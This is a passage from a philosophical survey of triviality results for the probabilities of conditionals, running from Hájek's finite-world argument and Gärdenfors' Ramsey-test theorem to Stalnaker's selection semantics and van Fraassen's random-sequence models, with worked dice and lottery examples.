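These proofs all compare different states of belief, but Hájek had published an argument in 1989 that uses only one. Suppose a fair lottery has three tickets and exactly one winner. There are three possible worlds, one for each ticket that could win, and each has a probability of 1/3. Every proposition is a set of these worlds, so its probability must be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. But the probability that ticket 1 won, given that ticket 1 or ticket 2 won, is 1/2. No proposition has that probability, so none can be the content of "if ticket 1 or ticket 2 won, ticket 1 did".

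The proof uses the equation and the assumption that there are only finitely many worlds, but neither closure nor fixed content. Describing the worlds in more detail can supply a proposition with the right probability, but it also introduces new conditionals that no proposition matches. If we also toss a fair coin, there are six equally likely worlds and many propositions with a probability of 1/2. But with six equally likely worlds, such as the results of rolling a fair die, every proposition has a probability that is a multiple of 1/6, while "if it wasn't a six, it was a five" has a conditional probability of 1/5. With n equally likely worlds, the probability of one world given that a certain other world is not actual is 1/(n − 1). When n is more than 2, this lies strictly between 1/n and 2/n, so no proposition has it. Hájek proved a similar result for every nontrivial finite case, even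 when the worlds are not equally likely.

Węgrecki and Wroński (2023) show in *Revisiting the Conditional Construal of Conditional Probability* that any finite probability space can be extended to a larger finite one that satisfies the equation for all the original propositions, with conditionals nested to any chosen depth. This doesn't contradict Hájek, because the propositions that appear only in the larger space need not satisfy the equation. A finite model can therefore include all the conditionals about lottery tickets, in a single state of belief, but satisfying the equation for every proposition requires infinitely many worlds.

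### A conditional and its antecedent

*Probabilities of conditionals* (2012), a New York University handout signed CD and JH, explains what the equation requires using two rules that hold in most theories of conditionals: modus ponens, and a rule called and-to-if, which lets us infer "if A, B" from "A and B".

1. P((A → B) and A) = P(A and B). By modus ponens, B is true wherever A and A → B are. By and-to-if, A → B is true wherever A and B are.
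2. Dividing both sides by P(A), we get P(A → B|A) = P(B|A).
3. By the equation, P(A → B) = P(B|A).
4. Therefore P(A → B) = P(A → B|A).

Line 4 means that A → B is probabilistically independent of A, so learning A and nothing more leaves the probability of the conditional unchanged. The steps work in reverse, so given the two rules, the equation holds exactly when the conditional is independent of its antecedent. This independence seems natural. Hearing that the roll was low should not make anyone more or less confident that if it was low, it was a two. The material conditional lacks this feature, since its probability would fall from 2/3 to 1/3 after hearing this. *Revisiting McGee's Probabilistic Analysis of Conditionals* (Cantwell 2022) uses independence as the basic principle in rebuilding Vann McGee's theory of how probable conditionals are.

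But a fixed proposition X can't be independent of A in every state of belief, unless one of them is true at every world or at none. Suppose both are true at some worlds and false at others. Then X must have different truth values at some A-world and some not-A-world, because otherwise it would have the same truth value everywhere. Someone who divides her credence equally between two such worlds has credence 1/2 in X, but her credence in X given A is either 1 or 0.

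Earlier we found that, for someone who knows only that the die is fair, "it was a two or a five" has the same probability as a two given a low roll. It is also independent of "it was low", since its probability is 1/3 whether the roll was low or high. Suppose she then glimpses the die in dim light, and her credence becomes 0.48 in a two, 0.48 in a four, and 0.01 in each of the other numbers. Her credence in "it was a two or a five" is now 0.49, but her credence in a two given a low roll is 0.48/0.50, or 0.96. She hasn't ruled out any number, so the mismatch isn't due to excessive certainty.

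Ned Hall proved that if Stalnaker's thesis is true, then for any two different rational credence functions, some proposition has probability 1 on one of them and 0 on the other. An example shows how a small disagreement starts to grow. Ed thinks a die is fair. Fay gives a one and a two a probability of 1/4 each, and each of the other numbers 1/8. Fay's credence in a proposition about the number is never more than 3/2 of Ed's. But Ed's credence in a one, given that it wasn't a two, is 1/5, and Fay's is 1/3, which is 5/3 as high. By the thesis, these are also their credences in the conditional "If it wasn't a two, it was a one." So if this conditional is a proposition, it must distinguish worlds more finely than by the number rolled, and Ed and Fay must disagree more about some of those finer distinctions than about any number. Conditionals about these finer distinctions raise the ratio again,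 and it has no upper limit.

It is hard to believe that two people who disagree slightly about a die must each be certain of something the other is certain is false. The theorem also applies to one person before and after she learns something. Neither conditionalization nor Jeffrey's more cautious rule can raise a probability from 0 to 1, so Hall's result covers the cases in Lewis's proofs. If the conditional has the same content after Alice learns that the roll wasn't a two, and Stalnaker's thesis holds in full, then some proposition has gone from probability 0 to 1 just because of what she learned about the number, which neither rule allows.

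### Rejecting a premise

Lewis's main reason for fixed content was that people disagree about conditionals and change their minds about them. In 1976 he asked how they could do this if "if A, B" expressed a different proposition for each state of belief. This is a reason to want fixed content, but it doesn't prove that conditionals have it, and by 1986 Lewis described the alternative as a rival hypothesis that his arguments did not rule out. Van Fraassen had shown in 1976 that a single state of belief can satisfy the equation if we either weaken the logic of conditionals or limit which conditionals can contain others.

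Without such limits, a contradiction can arise even in one state of belief. The New York University handout includes a proof by Stalnaker, which we can apply to the die. Let D be "either it was low, or if it was low it was a two". By independence, the conditional inside D has a probability of 1/3 among the high worlds, so P(D) = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. The probability of a two given D is then (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4, and by the equation this is also the probability of "if D, it was a two". In Stalnaker's logic, "if D, it was a two" entails "if it was low, it was a two", which entails D. So "if D, it was a two" is false wherever D is false. But it must also be independent of its antecedent, D, so its overall probability must be 0, which contradicts the 1/4 we derived from the equation. Giving up fixed content is therefore not enough to save Stalnaker's thesis together with his logic.

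Van Fraassen rejects closure. He compares some conditionals with G. E. Moore's "It is snowing and I do not believe that it is snowing", which could be true though nobody could rationally believe it. Suppose a match is wet and nobody strikes it. "The match is not struck, and it is not the case that if it is struck it will burn" may be quite probable. But a person who became certain of this would be certain that the match is not struck, so she would have no conditional probability of its burning if struck to justify denying the conditional. She therefore can't conditionalize on every proposition with positive probability, as closure requires. When Hájek suggested in correspondence that this was a major objection to the equation, van Fraassen answered that the same thing happens without conditionals. "Six won't come up, but the chance of a six is not zero" can be probable, yet anyone certain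 of it would be sure that a six has some chance while giving it no credence.

The comparison explains why closure can fail for some unusual propositions, but not why it would fail for "it wasn't a two", which is an ordinary thing to learn from a friend who has looked under a cup. Hájek's proof requires only that proposition. To block the proof, van Fraassen also needs his suggestion that people with different credences may express different propositions with the same conditional sentence, which means giving up fixed content as well.

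Wayne Davis suggested to Lewis that one could argue instead for rejecting closure, since Adams' thesis is compelling and needs an explanation, and closure would rule the explanation out. Lewis replied that closure rules out only one explanation. He had come to prefer Jackson's, which keeps closure and fixed content but has the difficulties already described in accounting for what people believe when they don't say anything.

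Branden Fitelson, in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals* (2019), has a different complaint about the step from the theorems to the rejection of Adams' thesis, which he states as a claim about the probabilities of conditionals. He argues that the step relies on an implausibly strong idea of what makes a constraint on credences a rational requirement, and that Lewis later abandoned this idea in other contexts. He also holds that a simple model can obey the thesis and avoid all the existing triviality results. Not every rational requirement has to hold in every state that a person could reach by learning. But a defender of a weaker requirement has to say which states are exempt, and the state of someone who has learned that it wasn't a two is a poor candidate, because she clearly should have no confidence that it was a two if it was low.

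The remaining premise is that conditionals obey the ordinary laws of probability. Ciardelli and Ommundsen deny that the law of total probability holds for them, which removes the first line of Lewis's proof. Adams and Edgington have reason to agree, since they don't think P(B|A) is the probability of a proposition. Mura (2021), in *Bypassing Lewis Triviality Results*, keeps truth conditions and modifies a theory of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in which a conditional can be true, false or neither. Mura gives generalized laws of probability for such sentences, which reduce to the standard ones for sentences that are always either true or false.

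The main responses give up the following premises:

- Lewis, Jackson and Williamson, who accept the material conditional, give up the equation as a claim about the probability that a conditional is true.
- Philosophers who let the proposition vary with the state of belief, as van Fraassen does, give up fixed content. If they also accept Stalnaker's logic, they must restrict the equation to simpler conditionals.
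- Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz give up closure for conditionals, and keep conditionalization for ordinary propositions.
- Węgrecki and Wroński give up the equation for propositions outside the original finite space.
- Fitelson gives up the assumption that a rational requirement must hold in every state the proofs consider.
- Adams and Edgington give up the assumption that A → B is a proposition, and with it the application of ordinary probability to conditionals.
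- Mura gives up the assumption that a conditional is true or false at every world, and replaces the ordinary laws of probability with more general ones.

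## Does the difficulty remain when belief is all or nothing?

The difficulty remains when we describe people only by what they accept, what they rule out and what they leave open. This matters because a defender of conditional propositions might attribute the earlier results to the use of numerical degrees of belief. Most people who believe that Bob is home if Ann is out have never given that belief a degree, and without degrees there is no ratio for a proposition to match.

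### Live possibilities

A world is live for a person if her beliefs don't rule it out. She accepts an ordinary proposition when it is true at all her live worlds. The Ramsey test suggests that if A is true at some of her live worlds, she accepts "if A, B" exactly when B is true at every live world where A is true. Suppose that accepting "if A, B" in such cases means accepting some fixed proposition X, and that any set of worlds could be somebody's live worlds. We can then find where X is true by considering people with only one or two live worlds.

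- Take a world where A and B are both true. Someone for whom only this world is live accepts the conditional, so X is true there.
- Take a world where A is true and B is false. Someone for whom only this world is live doesn't accept the conditional, so X is false there.
- Take a world where A is false. Suppose someone has two live worlds, this one and a world where A and B are both true. B is true at her only live A-world, so she accepts the conditional. X must then be true at both worlds.

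So X is the material conditional. It also fits people with more live worlds, since A ⊃ B is true at all of those worlds exactly when none of them has A true and B false.

But people also reject conditionals, and the material conditional doesn't fit the way they do so. A listener who hears that the roll of the covered die wasn't a two will firmly deny that if it was low, it was a two. To deny an ordinary proposition is to believe that it is false. She doesn't believe that the material conditional is false, because it is true at worlds 4, 5 and 6, which she hasn't ruled out. On the material reading, she should have no opinion.

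### Gibbard's collapse

In 1980 Allan Gibbard reached the material conditional without mentioning belief. His argument relies on import-export, the principle that "if A, then if B, C" is equivalent to "if A and B, C". For example, "If Smith attends, then if Jones attends, a quorum will be present" seems to mean the same as "If Smith and Jones attend, a quorum will be present". Vann McGee called the equivalence "a fact of English usage".

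Gibbard only sketched his proof. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2020), in *Gibbardian Collapse and Trivalent Conditionals*, spell out its premises:

- Import-export.
- Strength: A → B entails A ⊃ B.
- Entailment: if A logically entails B, then A → B is a logical truth.
- Substitution: we can replace the antecedent of a conditional with a logically equivalent one.
- Ordinary logic: the material conditional obeys the classical rules.

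The proof then takes five steps.

1. "A and B" entails B. By entailment, (A and B) → B is a logical truth.
2. "(A ⊃ B) and A" is equivalent to "A and B". By substitution, ((A ⊃ B) and A) → B is a logical truth.
3. By import-export, (A ⊃ B) → (A → B) is a logical truth.
4. By strength, (A ⊃ B) ⊃ (A → B) is a logical truth.
5. Therefore A ⊃ B entails A → B. By strength, A → B also entails A ⊃ B, so the two are equivalent.

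For the die, line 3 is "if it was either high or a two, then if it was low, it was a two", which is hard to deny. A five is high, so it is either high or a two. Line 4 therefore has the much stranger consequence that if the roll was in fact a five, the conditional "if it was low, it was a two" is true.

Égré and colleagues consider strength and entailment fairly weak premises. Strength holds in every theory that makes a conditional false when its antecedent is true and its consequent is false, and the proof uses entailment only for the step from "A and B" to B. They think substitution and ordinary logic are stronger assumptions than they seem, and they favour logics with a third truth value, some of which keep import-export and avoid the collapse.

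McGee kept import-export and gave up modus ponens for conditionals whose consequent is itself a conditional. This blocks line 4, where the consequent is A → B. But Branden Fitelson showed in 2013 that a similar collapse follows without modus ponens. Given a weak background logic, import-export for logical truths alone makes "if A, B" equivalent to a conditional that is true whenever A is false. Mandelkern also observes that, apart from the material analysis, every theory he knows of that validates import-export invalidates "if A, then A".

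Stalnaker and Lewis rejected import-export in their logics, so they had to explain why English seems to obey it. Khoo and Mandelkern offer an explanation in *Triviality Results and the Relationship between Logical and Natural Languages*, but grant that they can't find a pair of English sentences that violates import-export. For example, neither "If it's raining and Bob brought his umbrella, it's raining" nor "If it's raining, then if Bob brought his umbrella, it's raining" can be false.

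The best attempt at a counterexample concerns a match that is unlikely to light if struck, but that someone will probably throw into a campfire. "If the match is struck and it will ignite, it will ignite" is trivial, while "If the match will ignite, it will ignite if struck" seems false. Khoo and Mandelkern reply that "will ignite" changes meaning between the two sentences. It can mean that the match is capable of igniting, or that it will ignite at a certain time. If we use the second meaning throughout, both sentences are trivial.

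They conclude that the equivalence holds between sentences, whereas Gibbard's proof requires it to hold between propositions. The words "if it was low, it was a two" may express one proposition on their own and another after "if it was even". They separate the two versions of the equivalence by using phrases such as "what she said", which refer back to a proposition someone has already expressed. Suppose a speaker says of a die roll, "If it was low, it was a two", and her sentence expresses the proposition that the roll was a two or a five. "If it was even, what she said is true" is then open to doubt, because the roll could have been a four. But "If it was even, then if it was low, it was a two" is certain.

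Ciardelli and Ommundsen use the same certainty to defend import-export. If the simple conditional about the die expressed a fixed proposition with a probability of 1/3, its probability given an even roll could be at most 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. They count this shortfall from certainty as a mistake in any theory in which import-export fails. Khoo and Mandelkern can allow the English sentence to be certain, but only because its inner conditional has a different content than it has on its own.

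### Changing one's mind

Even if Gibbard's conclusion were right about the truth of conditionals, the material conditional would not fit the beliefs of people who think the antecedent is false. Suppose a friend who has looked under the cup says the roll was high, and the listener believes him. She has no live low worlds, so she accepts both "low ⊃ two" and "low ⊃ not two". But if she considers that her friend may have misread the die, she will have no view on whether a low roll was a two. Her conditional beliefs depend on what she would believe if she gave up her belief that the roll was high, and a list of her live worlds doesn't include this information.

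Theories of belief revision supply it. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a set of principles for revising beliefs rationally, now known by their initials as AGM. In these theories a state of belief is a set K of accepted sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. The revised set K*A is what the person would accept after changing K as little as possible to accept A. Gärdenfors hoped to derive a logic of conditionals from such principles by way of the Ramsey test, but in *Belief revisions and the Ramsey test for conditionals* (1986) he proved that the following four conflict:

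- The Ramsey test: K contains A → B exactly when K*A contains B.
- Success: K*A contains A.
- Consistency: if A is consistent, so is K*A.
- Preservation: if A is compatible with K, then K*A contains everything in K.

This version of the Ramsey test treats conditionals as ordinary members of K, the set of sentences a person believes. The proof also assumes that if she adds a sentence compatible with her beliefs and draws the logical consequences, the result is another state of belief to which the principles apply.

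Suppose Tom, Una and Vera start with the same beliefs about the covered die, which leave open whether it shows a one, a two or a three. Each then gets a different report.

1. Tom learns that it was a one or a two. If he revised his beliefs to accept that it wasn't a one, he would still believe that it was a one or a two, by preservation. By success, he would also believe that it wasn't a one, and so he would conclude that it was a two. By the Ramsey test, Tom accepts "if it wasn't a one, it was a two".
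2. Una learns that it was a one or a three. By the same reasoning, she accepts "if it wasn't a one, it was a three".
3. Vera learns that it was a one. This entails both "it was a one or a two" and "it was a one or a three", so everything that follows from Tom's beliefs or from Una's also follows from hers. She therefore accepts both conditionals.
4. By the Ramsey test, if Vera revised her beliefs to accept that it wasn't a one, she would believe that it was a two and that it was a three. Her beliefs would be inconsistent.
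5. "It wasn't a one" is consistent. By consistency, Vera's revised beliefs must be consistent too, which contradicts line 4.

The same reasoning applies to any state that leaves open three mutually exclusive possibilities. (Lewis's proof about credences breaks down at the same point, for people who give positive credence to no more than two.)

Tom and Una are right to accept their conditionals, but Vera should accept neither. She believes it was a one or a two only because she believes it was a one, as in Edgington's example of the clock. If she stopped believing it was a one, she would have no reason to keep the disjunction.

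The proof applies preservation only to Tom and Una, who are both in doubt about whether it was a one. This is the situation in Ramsey's footnote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Horacio Arló-Costa and Isaac Levi proved in 1996 that the Ramsey test conflicts even with a version of preservation limited to such cases.

### Why the Ramsey test makes revision monotonic

Vera's trouble comes from a general consequence of putting conditionals into belief sets. Suppose H contains everything in K, and K*A contains B. By the Ramsey test, K contains A → B. Then H contains it too, and by the Ramsey test again, H*A contains B. So if one person believes everything another believes, this must still be true after both revise their beliefs by A. Logicians call this property monotonicity.

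Rational revision isn't monotonic. Vera believes everything that Tom believes about the roll, and also that it was a one. Yet on learning that it wasn't a one, Tom should conclude that it was a two and Vera should not. So a person who keeps all her ordinary beliefs and only adds to them can still lose a conditional belief, even if nothing she learns contradicts it. For example, "it was a one" doesn't contradict "if it wasn't a one, it was a two".

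If a person's beliefs are inconsistent, the Ramsey test causes a problem even without preservation. An inconsistent belief set contains every sentence, including every conditional, so by the Ramsey test, revising it by any sentence yields every sentence again. A person who once believed a contradiction could never recover, even if the new information were consistent. Arló-Costa used this in 1990 to show that the Ramsey test conflicts with the principle of consistency, at least if a theory allows inconsistent starting points.

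### Four ways to avoid the contradiction

Levi's *Iteration of Conditionals and the Ramsey Test* presents the theorem as a dilemma between the Ramsey test and preservation for anyone who explains conditionals by belief revision. Levi avoids the dilemma by denying that conditionals are objects of belief, and he can then keep all the other principles. On this view, a belief set K contains only factual sentences, and it supports "if A, B" when K*A contains B. Vera still has all of Tom's factual beliefs, but this no longer commits her to the conditionals that his beliefs support.

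Leitgeb develops a similar idea in *On the Ramsey Test without Triviality* (2010), which classifies the logically possible responses to Gärdenfors' theorem. He examines a response in which conditionals don't describe anything and have only the role in inference that the Ramsey test gives them.

Levi's solution fits what we want to say about Tom and Vera, but it makes compounds harder to explain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formal version, A and B must be factual sentences, and K supports the negation of "if A, B" whenever K*A doesn't contain B. Someone who knows nothing about the covered die would then support the negations of both "if it was low, it was a two" and "if it was low, it wasn't a two". This kind of negation expresses the lack of a conditional belief, but English speakers usually deny a conditional to express the opposite one, as the listener does when she has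 heard that the roll wasn't a two.

One option is to weaken preservation. This keeps conditionals in belief sets but threatens the most convincing inferences. In the example of the two balls, the woman concludes that if x isn't red, y is, because she still believes that at least one is red when she supposes that x isn't. Without preservation, nothing guarantees that she keeps this belief.

The best-known replacement is an operation that the computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon called update. It changes each live world separately, as little as possible, and then combines the results. Suppose someone tips the die so that it no longer shows a one. If it was a two, nothing needs to change, but if it was a one, it may now show a two, three, four or five. Tom should therefore believe only that it shows one of those four numbers. Update is monotonic, so it can satisfy the Ramsey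 test. It gives the right answer when someone has interfered with the die, but the wrong one when Tom merely learns that the roll wasn't a one, which is the kind of case indicative conditionals are about.

One response is to deny that learning is simple addition. Rott's *Conditionals and Theory Change* gives his own short proof of the theorem and discusses what we should give up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and several others doubt the assumption that a belief set remains acceptable after one adds a compatible sentence and draws the logical consequences. If the set contains conditionals, a new fact typically removes some of them, even when it is compatible with every fact the person already accepted. This blocks the third step, because Vera's state is no longer just the shared beliefs plus "it was a one". The response also describes Vera correctly, but a defender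 of conditional propositions then needs to explain why people should drop these propositions, and not others, when they receive information compatible with them.

One response is to change the Ramsey test. Gärdenfors, Rott, Levi and others have tried various restrictions on it, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arguably none has kept the intuitive appeal of the original idea.

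### Bradley's condition

A conflict also arises without any theory of how people revise their beliefs. Bradley (2000), in *A preservation condition for conditionals*, considers people who think that they might go to the beach but are certain that they won't go swimming. They can't sensibly think it possible that if they go to the beach, they will go swimming. Bradley's condition, which is different from the AGM principle of preservation, generalizes this:

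If P(A) > 0 and P(B) = 0, then P(A → B) = 0.

This follows from the equation, because P(B|A) is 0 whenever P(B) is 0 and P(A) is not. But it is much weaker, since it doesn't require an exact match at any value between 0 and 1. We can state it without numbers: if A is true at some live world and B is true at none, then A → B is true at none.

Suppose that A → B is a fixed proposition, and that A doesn't entail B.

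1. There is a world where A is true and B is false.
2. If A → B doesn't entail B either, there is a world where A → B is true and B is false.
3. Consider someone for whom only these worlds are live. She thinks A possible, and she is certain that B is false. But A → B is true at one of her live worlds, so she also thinks that possible, which violates the condition.

So if the condition holds in every state of belief, A → B must entail B whenever A does not entail B. For example, "it was low" doesn't entail "it was a two", so "if it was low, it was a two" would have to entail "it was a two". Nobody could then accept the conditional while leaving open that the roll was high.

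The rule about live possibilities requires the conditional to be true at every world where the roll was high, while Bradley's condition requires it to be false at all of them, so no set of worlds can satisfy both. Yet each seems right for the person with the covered die. The first describes when people should be certain of a conditional, and the second describes when they should rule it out.

Bradley took his result as a problem for any theory on which conditionals express sets of worlds. Mandelkern and Khoo (2018), in *Against Preservation*, reject the condition instead. In their example, a company sells 100 scratch tickets at a Thursday fundraiser, and 99 of them give the buyer Friday off. Only one ticket is left when Ginger arrives. Jim says, "If Ginger buys the last ticket, she will win," and Mark, who thinks she probably won't buy it, considers Jim's claim very likely. On Friday, Jim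 and Mark see Ginger at work, so they know she didn't win.

Suppose Mark thought the probability that Ginger would buy the last ticket was 0.1, whether or not it was a winner. On Thursday, the probability that the ticket was a winner was 0.99. The probability that Ginger wouldn't win was 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901, and the probability that she wouldn't win although the ticket was a winner was 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. When Mark learns that she didn't win, his credence that the ticket was a winner becomes 0.891/0.901, or about 0.989. Mandelkern and Khoo think he should have the same credence in what Jim said. He still thinks it just possible that she bought the ticket, and he is certain that she didn't win, so this would be a counterexample to Bradley's condition. They think the case works equally well if Jim had said on Thursday night, after the event, "If Ginger bought the last ticket, she won."

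They also argue that the condition leads to absurd results by itself. If it still applies after a person learns that B is false, her credence in A → B must fall to 0. By the law of total probability, all her earlier credence in A → B must have been in worlds where B is true, so P(A → B) can't be higher than P(B). But on Thursday Mark is 99% confident of Jim's conditional and only 9.9% confident that Ginger will win. This argument won't persuade Adams' followers, who deny that the law of total probability holds for conditionals. Mandelkern and Khoo see no reason to give up the law to save a condition that already has a counterexample.

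Mark may well be right to stand by what Jim said, but his credence of 0.989 is not his conditional belief on Friday. If he supposes on Friday that Ginger bought the ticket, he is certain that it was the one worthless card, because he knows she didn't win. Mandelkern and Khoo agree that if Mark himself said on Friday "If Ginger bought the last ticket, she won", the sentence would have probability zero. They replace Bradley's condition with a local version, which applies only when we judge a conditional in the context where someone asserts it, and they show that Stalnaker's theory satisfies it. On this account, Jim's sentence on Thursday expressed the proposition that the last ticket was a winner, and the same words on Friday would express a different proposition.

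### Conditional beliefs without conditional propositions

Tom and Vera illustrate why Leitgeb concludes that a conditional belief is a different mental state from a belief in a conditional. If Tom's conditional belief were a belief in a fixed proposition that followed from what he knows, Vera would have it too, because she knows everything he knows and more. But she lacks it without being irrational. The conditional belief isn't a belief in the material conditional either, because Vera accepts the material conditional.

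Leitgeb argues that conditional beliefs are still beliefs, because they meet three conditions that he thinks any belief must meet: it must have a content, help to determine what the person does, and have an internal structure that represents its content. Tom's belief has two propositions as its content, that it wasn't a one and that it was a two, and the belief would affect how he bet if he learned that it wasn't a one. Spohn (2013), in *A Ranking-Theoretic Approach to Conditionals*, likewise describes conditional belief as an attitude to two propositions that is generally neither true nor false, and models it with a ranking of possibilities.

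Some philosophers would add that every belief must have exactly one proposition as its content and be true exactly when that proposition is true. Conditional beliefs do not meet this condition, and Leitgeb denies that it is essential to belief. He also argues that what is available from a person's own point of view can justify her conditional belief. Tom, for instance, can justify his conditional belief by citing the report he heard and reasoning from it.

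The argument from Tom and Vera depends on the assumption that a conditional sentence expresses the same proposition for everyone. A philosopher who rejects this assumption can say that "if it wasn't a one, it was a two" expresses one proposition for Tom, who believes it, and another for Vera, who doesn't. Vera could then believe everything Tom believes, including the proposition the sentence expresses for him, and still be right to reject the sentence herself.

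## Can the proposition change with what the speaker knows?

Contextualists hold that the proposition a conditional expresses depends on what the speaker knows. On this view, Tom and Vera can both be right, because "if it wasn't a one, it was a two" can express a different proposition for each of them. Lewis's proof also fails if the content of a conditional changes when a person learns something. Stalnaker proposed the best-known rule for how a person's information determines the proposition.

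### The selected world

In 1968 Stalnaker looked for truth conditions that would fit the Ramsey test. Suppose someone says "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock", and you don't touch it. Stalnaker considers a world where you do touch it, but which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual world. He counts the remark as true if you get a shock in that world.

A selection function f takes a proposition A and a world w, and picks a single world where A is true. "If A, B" is true at w exactly when B is true at f(A, w). If A is true at w, f picks w itself, so the conditional has the same truth value as B at w, and the choice of world matters only where A is false.

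For the covered die, suppose that f picks world 1 from world 4, world 2 from world 5, and world 3 from world 6. "If it was low, it was a two" is then true at worlds 2 and 5, so its probability is 1/3 for someone who knows only that the die is fair, as Adams' thesis requires. But if f picked world 3 from every high world, because 3 is the nearest low number, the conditional would be true only at world 2 and its probability would be 1/6.

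For indicative conditionals, Stalnaker adds a rule about what people take for granted. The participants in a conversation have ruled out some worlds, and the others are live. If A is true at some live world, then from any live world f must select a live world, so live worlds count as nearer than the ones people have ruled out. When the friend reports that the roll was even, only worlds 2, 4 and 6 remain live, and f must select world 2 from each of them. The conditional is now true at every live world, and the listener can be certain of it. The rule also allows Tom and Una to accept their conditionals. From world 1, Tom must select world 2 and Una must select world 3, because those are their only other live worlds.

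Stalnaker treats the inference from "A or B" to "if not A, B" in the same way. It is invalid on his semantics, because "Ann or Mary cooked the dinner" may be true only because Ann cooked it. But if people accept the disjunction and still think that Ann may not have cooked, then Mary cooked in every world they consider possible where Ann didn't. They can therefore accept "if Ann didn't cook it, Mary did", and so Stalnaker calls the inference reasonable.

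In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Edgington finds it unnatural that a conditional's content should shift with what the speaker knows. In her example, someone conjectures that if Ann isn't home, Bob is, and we have no opinion. Then we learn that at least one of them is home, and we accept the conjecture. We seem to now believe the same thing we were wondering about, but Stalnaker holds that we accept a different proposition expressed in the same words.

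Edgington also objects that the rule helps only when people have ruled something out. Suppose we become 95% sure that Ann or Bob is home, and are 50% sure that Ann is. The probability that only Bob is home is then 45%, and the probability that neither is home is 5%, so we should be 90% confident that if Ann isn't home, Bob is. But we haven't ruled out worlds where neither is home, so Stalnaker's rule gives us no reason to think that the selected world is probably one where Bob is home.

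Her example of the short straws shows that similarity can give the wrong probability. You are about to pick one of 100 straws that look alike. Ninety are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. The probability that if you pick a straw over 10 cm, it is under 15 cm seems to be 10%, because only one of the ten straws over 10 cm is under 15 cm. But on the similarity account, the conditional is also true if you pick a 10 cm straw, because the most similar world in which your straw is longer is one in which it is 11 cm. The conditional is then true for those 90 straws and the 11 cm straw, so its probability is 91%.

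Bacon (2014), in *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context*, notes that Stalnaker does not use the everyday notion of similarity to fix truth conditions. This lets Stalnaker reject the 91% figure, but he still has to explain why the right figure is 10%. He also holds that if several worlds are equally near and B is true at only some of them, the conditional is neither true nor false. Edgington replies that if 90% of the red balls in a bag have a black spot, it is more useful to hear that "if I pick a red ball, it will have a black spot" is 90% likely than that it is indeterminate.

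### Drawing worlds at random

In 1976 van Fraassen got the right probabilities by replacing similarity with chance. Imagine an endless sequence of rolls of a fair die. The first roll is the actual one, and the others matter only when the antecedent is false. "If it was low, it was a two" is true of a sequence if the first low number in it is a two. So it is true of a sequence that begins 5, 4, 2 and false of one that begins 5, 6, 3.

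Each sequence represents a very detailed possible world, which settles what number came up and also what number came up if it was low. A set of sequences is therefore a proposition in the usual sense, though other philosophers use sequences to build contents that are not propositions. To find the probability of the conditional, we add up the ways in which it can be true. The first roll may be a two (1/6). Or the first roll may be high and the second a two (1/2 × 1/6), or the first two may be high and the third a two (1/4 × 1/6), and so on:

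P(low → two) = 1/6 + 1/2 × 1/6 + 1/4 × 1/6 + … = (1/6)/(1 − 1/2) = 1/3.

The chance that no low number ever comes up is zero. In general, each term is P(not A) times the one before it, so the sum is P(A and B)/(1 − P(not A)), which is P(B|A). For the straws, the sum is 0.01/(1 − 0.9), or 10%.

Since there are infinitely many sequences, Hájek's argument from the small number of propositions about a lottery doesn't apply. Bacon defends the extra possibilities. When a die has landed on a one and I don't know this, I also don't know which number it landed on if it landed on a five or a six. So a world in which it landed on a one is several possibilities rather than one.

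If the listener keeps the same proposition after learning that the roll wasn't a two, she discards only the sequences that begin with a two. A two is still the first low number in some of the remaining sequences, so her credence in the conditional is 1/5. Bob reached the same absurd credence by treating the conditional as a fixed proposition. Boylan and Mandelkern, in *Triviality and Tenability*, avoid this result by making the conditional depend on the speaker's evidence E. It is then true of a sequence if B is true at the first world that fits both A and E. For the listener, that world is now the first one with a low number other than a two, so her credence is 0.

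If the content varies, Lewis's proof goes wrong where it takes the probability of the conditional, given that the roll wasn't a two, to be 0. That is right for the proposition the listener expresses after she hears the report, but for the one she expressed before, it is 1/5. The law of total probability then gives 1 × 1/6 + 1/5 × 5/6 = 1/3, as the equation requires. But after the report she still has a credence of 1/5 in the old proposition, and it is hard to say what she is still unsure of, since she knows everything about the roll that bears on whether it was a two.

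### The limits of the construction

Van Fraassen proved two theorems about what a single state of belief can satisfy. In both, he extends an arbitrary probability function to cover conditionals. The New York University handout gives the exact statements.

- The equation can hold for all conditionals, however deeply nested, if they obey only a weak logic called CE. As Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz set out van Fraassen's minimal rules, "if A, B" and "if A, C" together amount to "if A, B and C", and the same holds with "or" in place of "and". A together with "if A, B" amounts to "A and B", and "if A, A" is always true.
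- Conditionals can obey all of Stalnaker's logic if we require the equation only when the antecedent contains no conditional, or is itself a simple conditional. The consequent can be anything. The random sequences provide a model of this kind.

In 1970 Stalnaker hoped to have both the equation and his logic without restriction. He later proved this impossible, even for one person at one time. The contradiction we derived earlier about the die is an instance of his proof, which relies on a cautious form of strengthening the antecedent, the inference from "if X, Y" and "if X, Z" to "if X and Y, Z".

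1. Suppose "if X, Y" entails X, and P(X) is between 0 and 1. The conditional is false wherever X is false, so its probability given not X is 0.
2. The equation makes a conditional independent of its antecedent. So "if X, Y" has probability 0 overall, and P(Y|X) is 0 too.
3. Now take any A and B such that "A and B" has positive probability, and let D be "either A, or if A, B". "If D, then A and B" gives us both "if D, A" and "if D, B". By cautious strengthening, we can infer "if D and A, B". Since A entails D, this is just "if A, B".
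4. "If A, B" entails D. So "if D, then A and B" entails D, its own antecedent, and by step 2, P(A and B|D) is 0.
5. But "A and B" also entails D, so P(A and B|D) equals P(A and B)/P(D), which is positive. This contradicts step 4.

The proof works whenever D is uncertain, which it is if A is uncertain and B is uncertain given A. D joins a conditional to another proposition with "or", so it falls outside the cases van Fraassen's sequences cover. In the die example, where A is "it was low" and B is "it was a two", the sequences give "if D, it was a two" a probability of 1/6, but the probability of a two given D is 1/4.

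### Bacon's version

Bacon wants the equation to hold for conditionals with complicated antecedents too, since people seem to judge these by conditional probability. Suppose that seven of ten vases would break if dropped, that two of those seven are priceless, and that an earthquake may have knocked some vases off their shelves. The sentence "Vase eight is priceless if it broke if it was dropped" seems to have a probability of 2/7.

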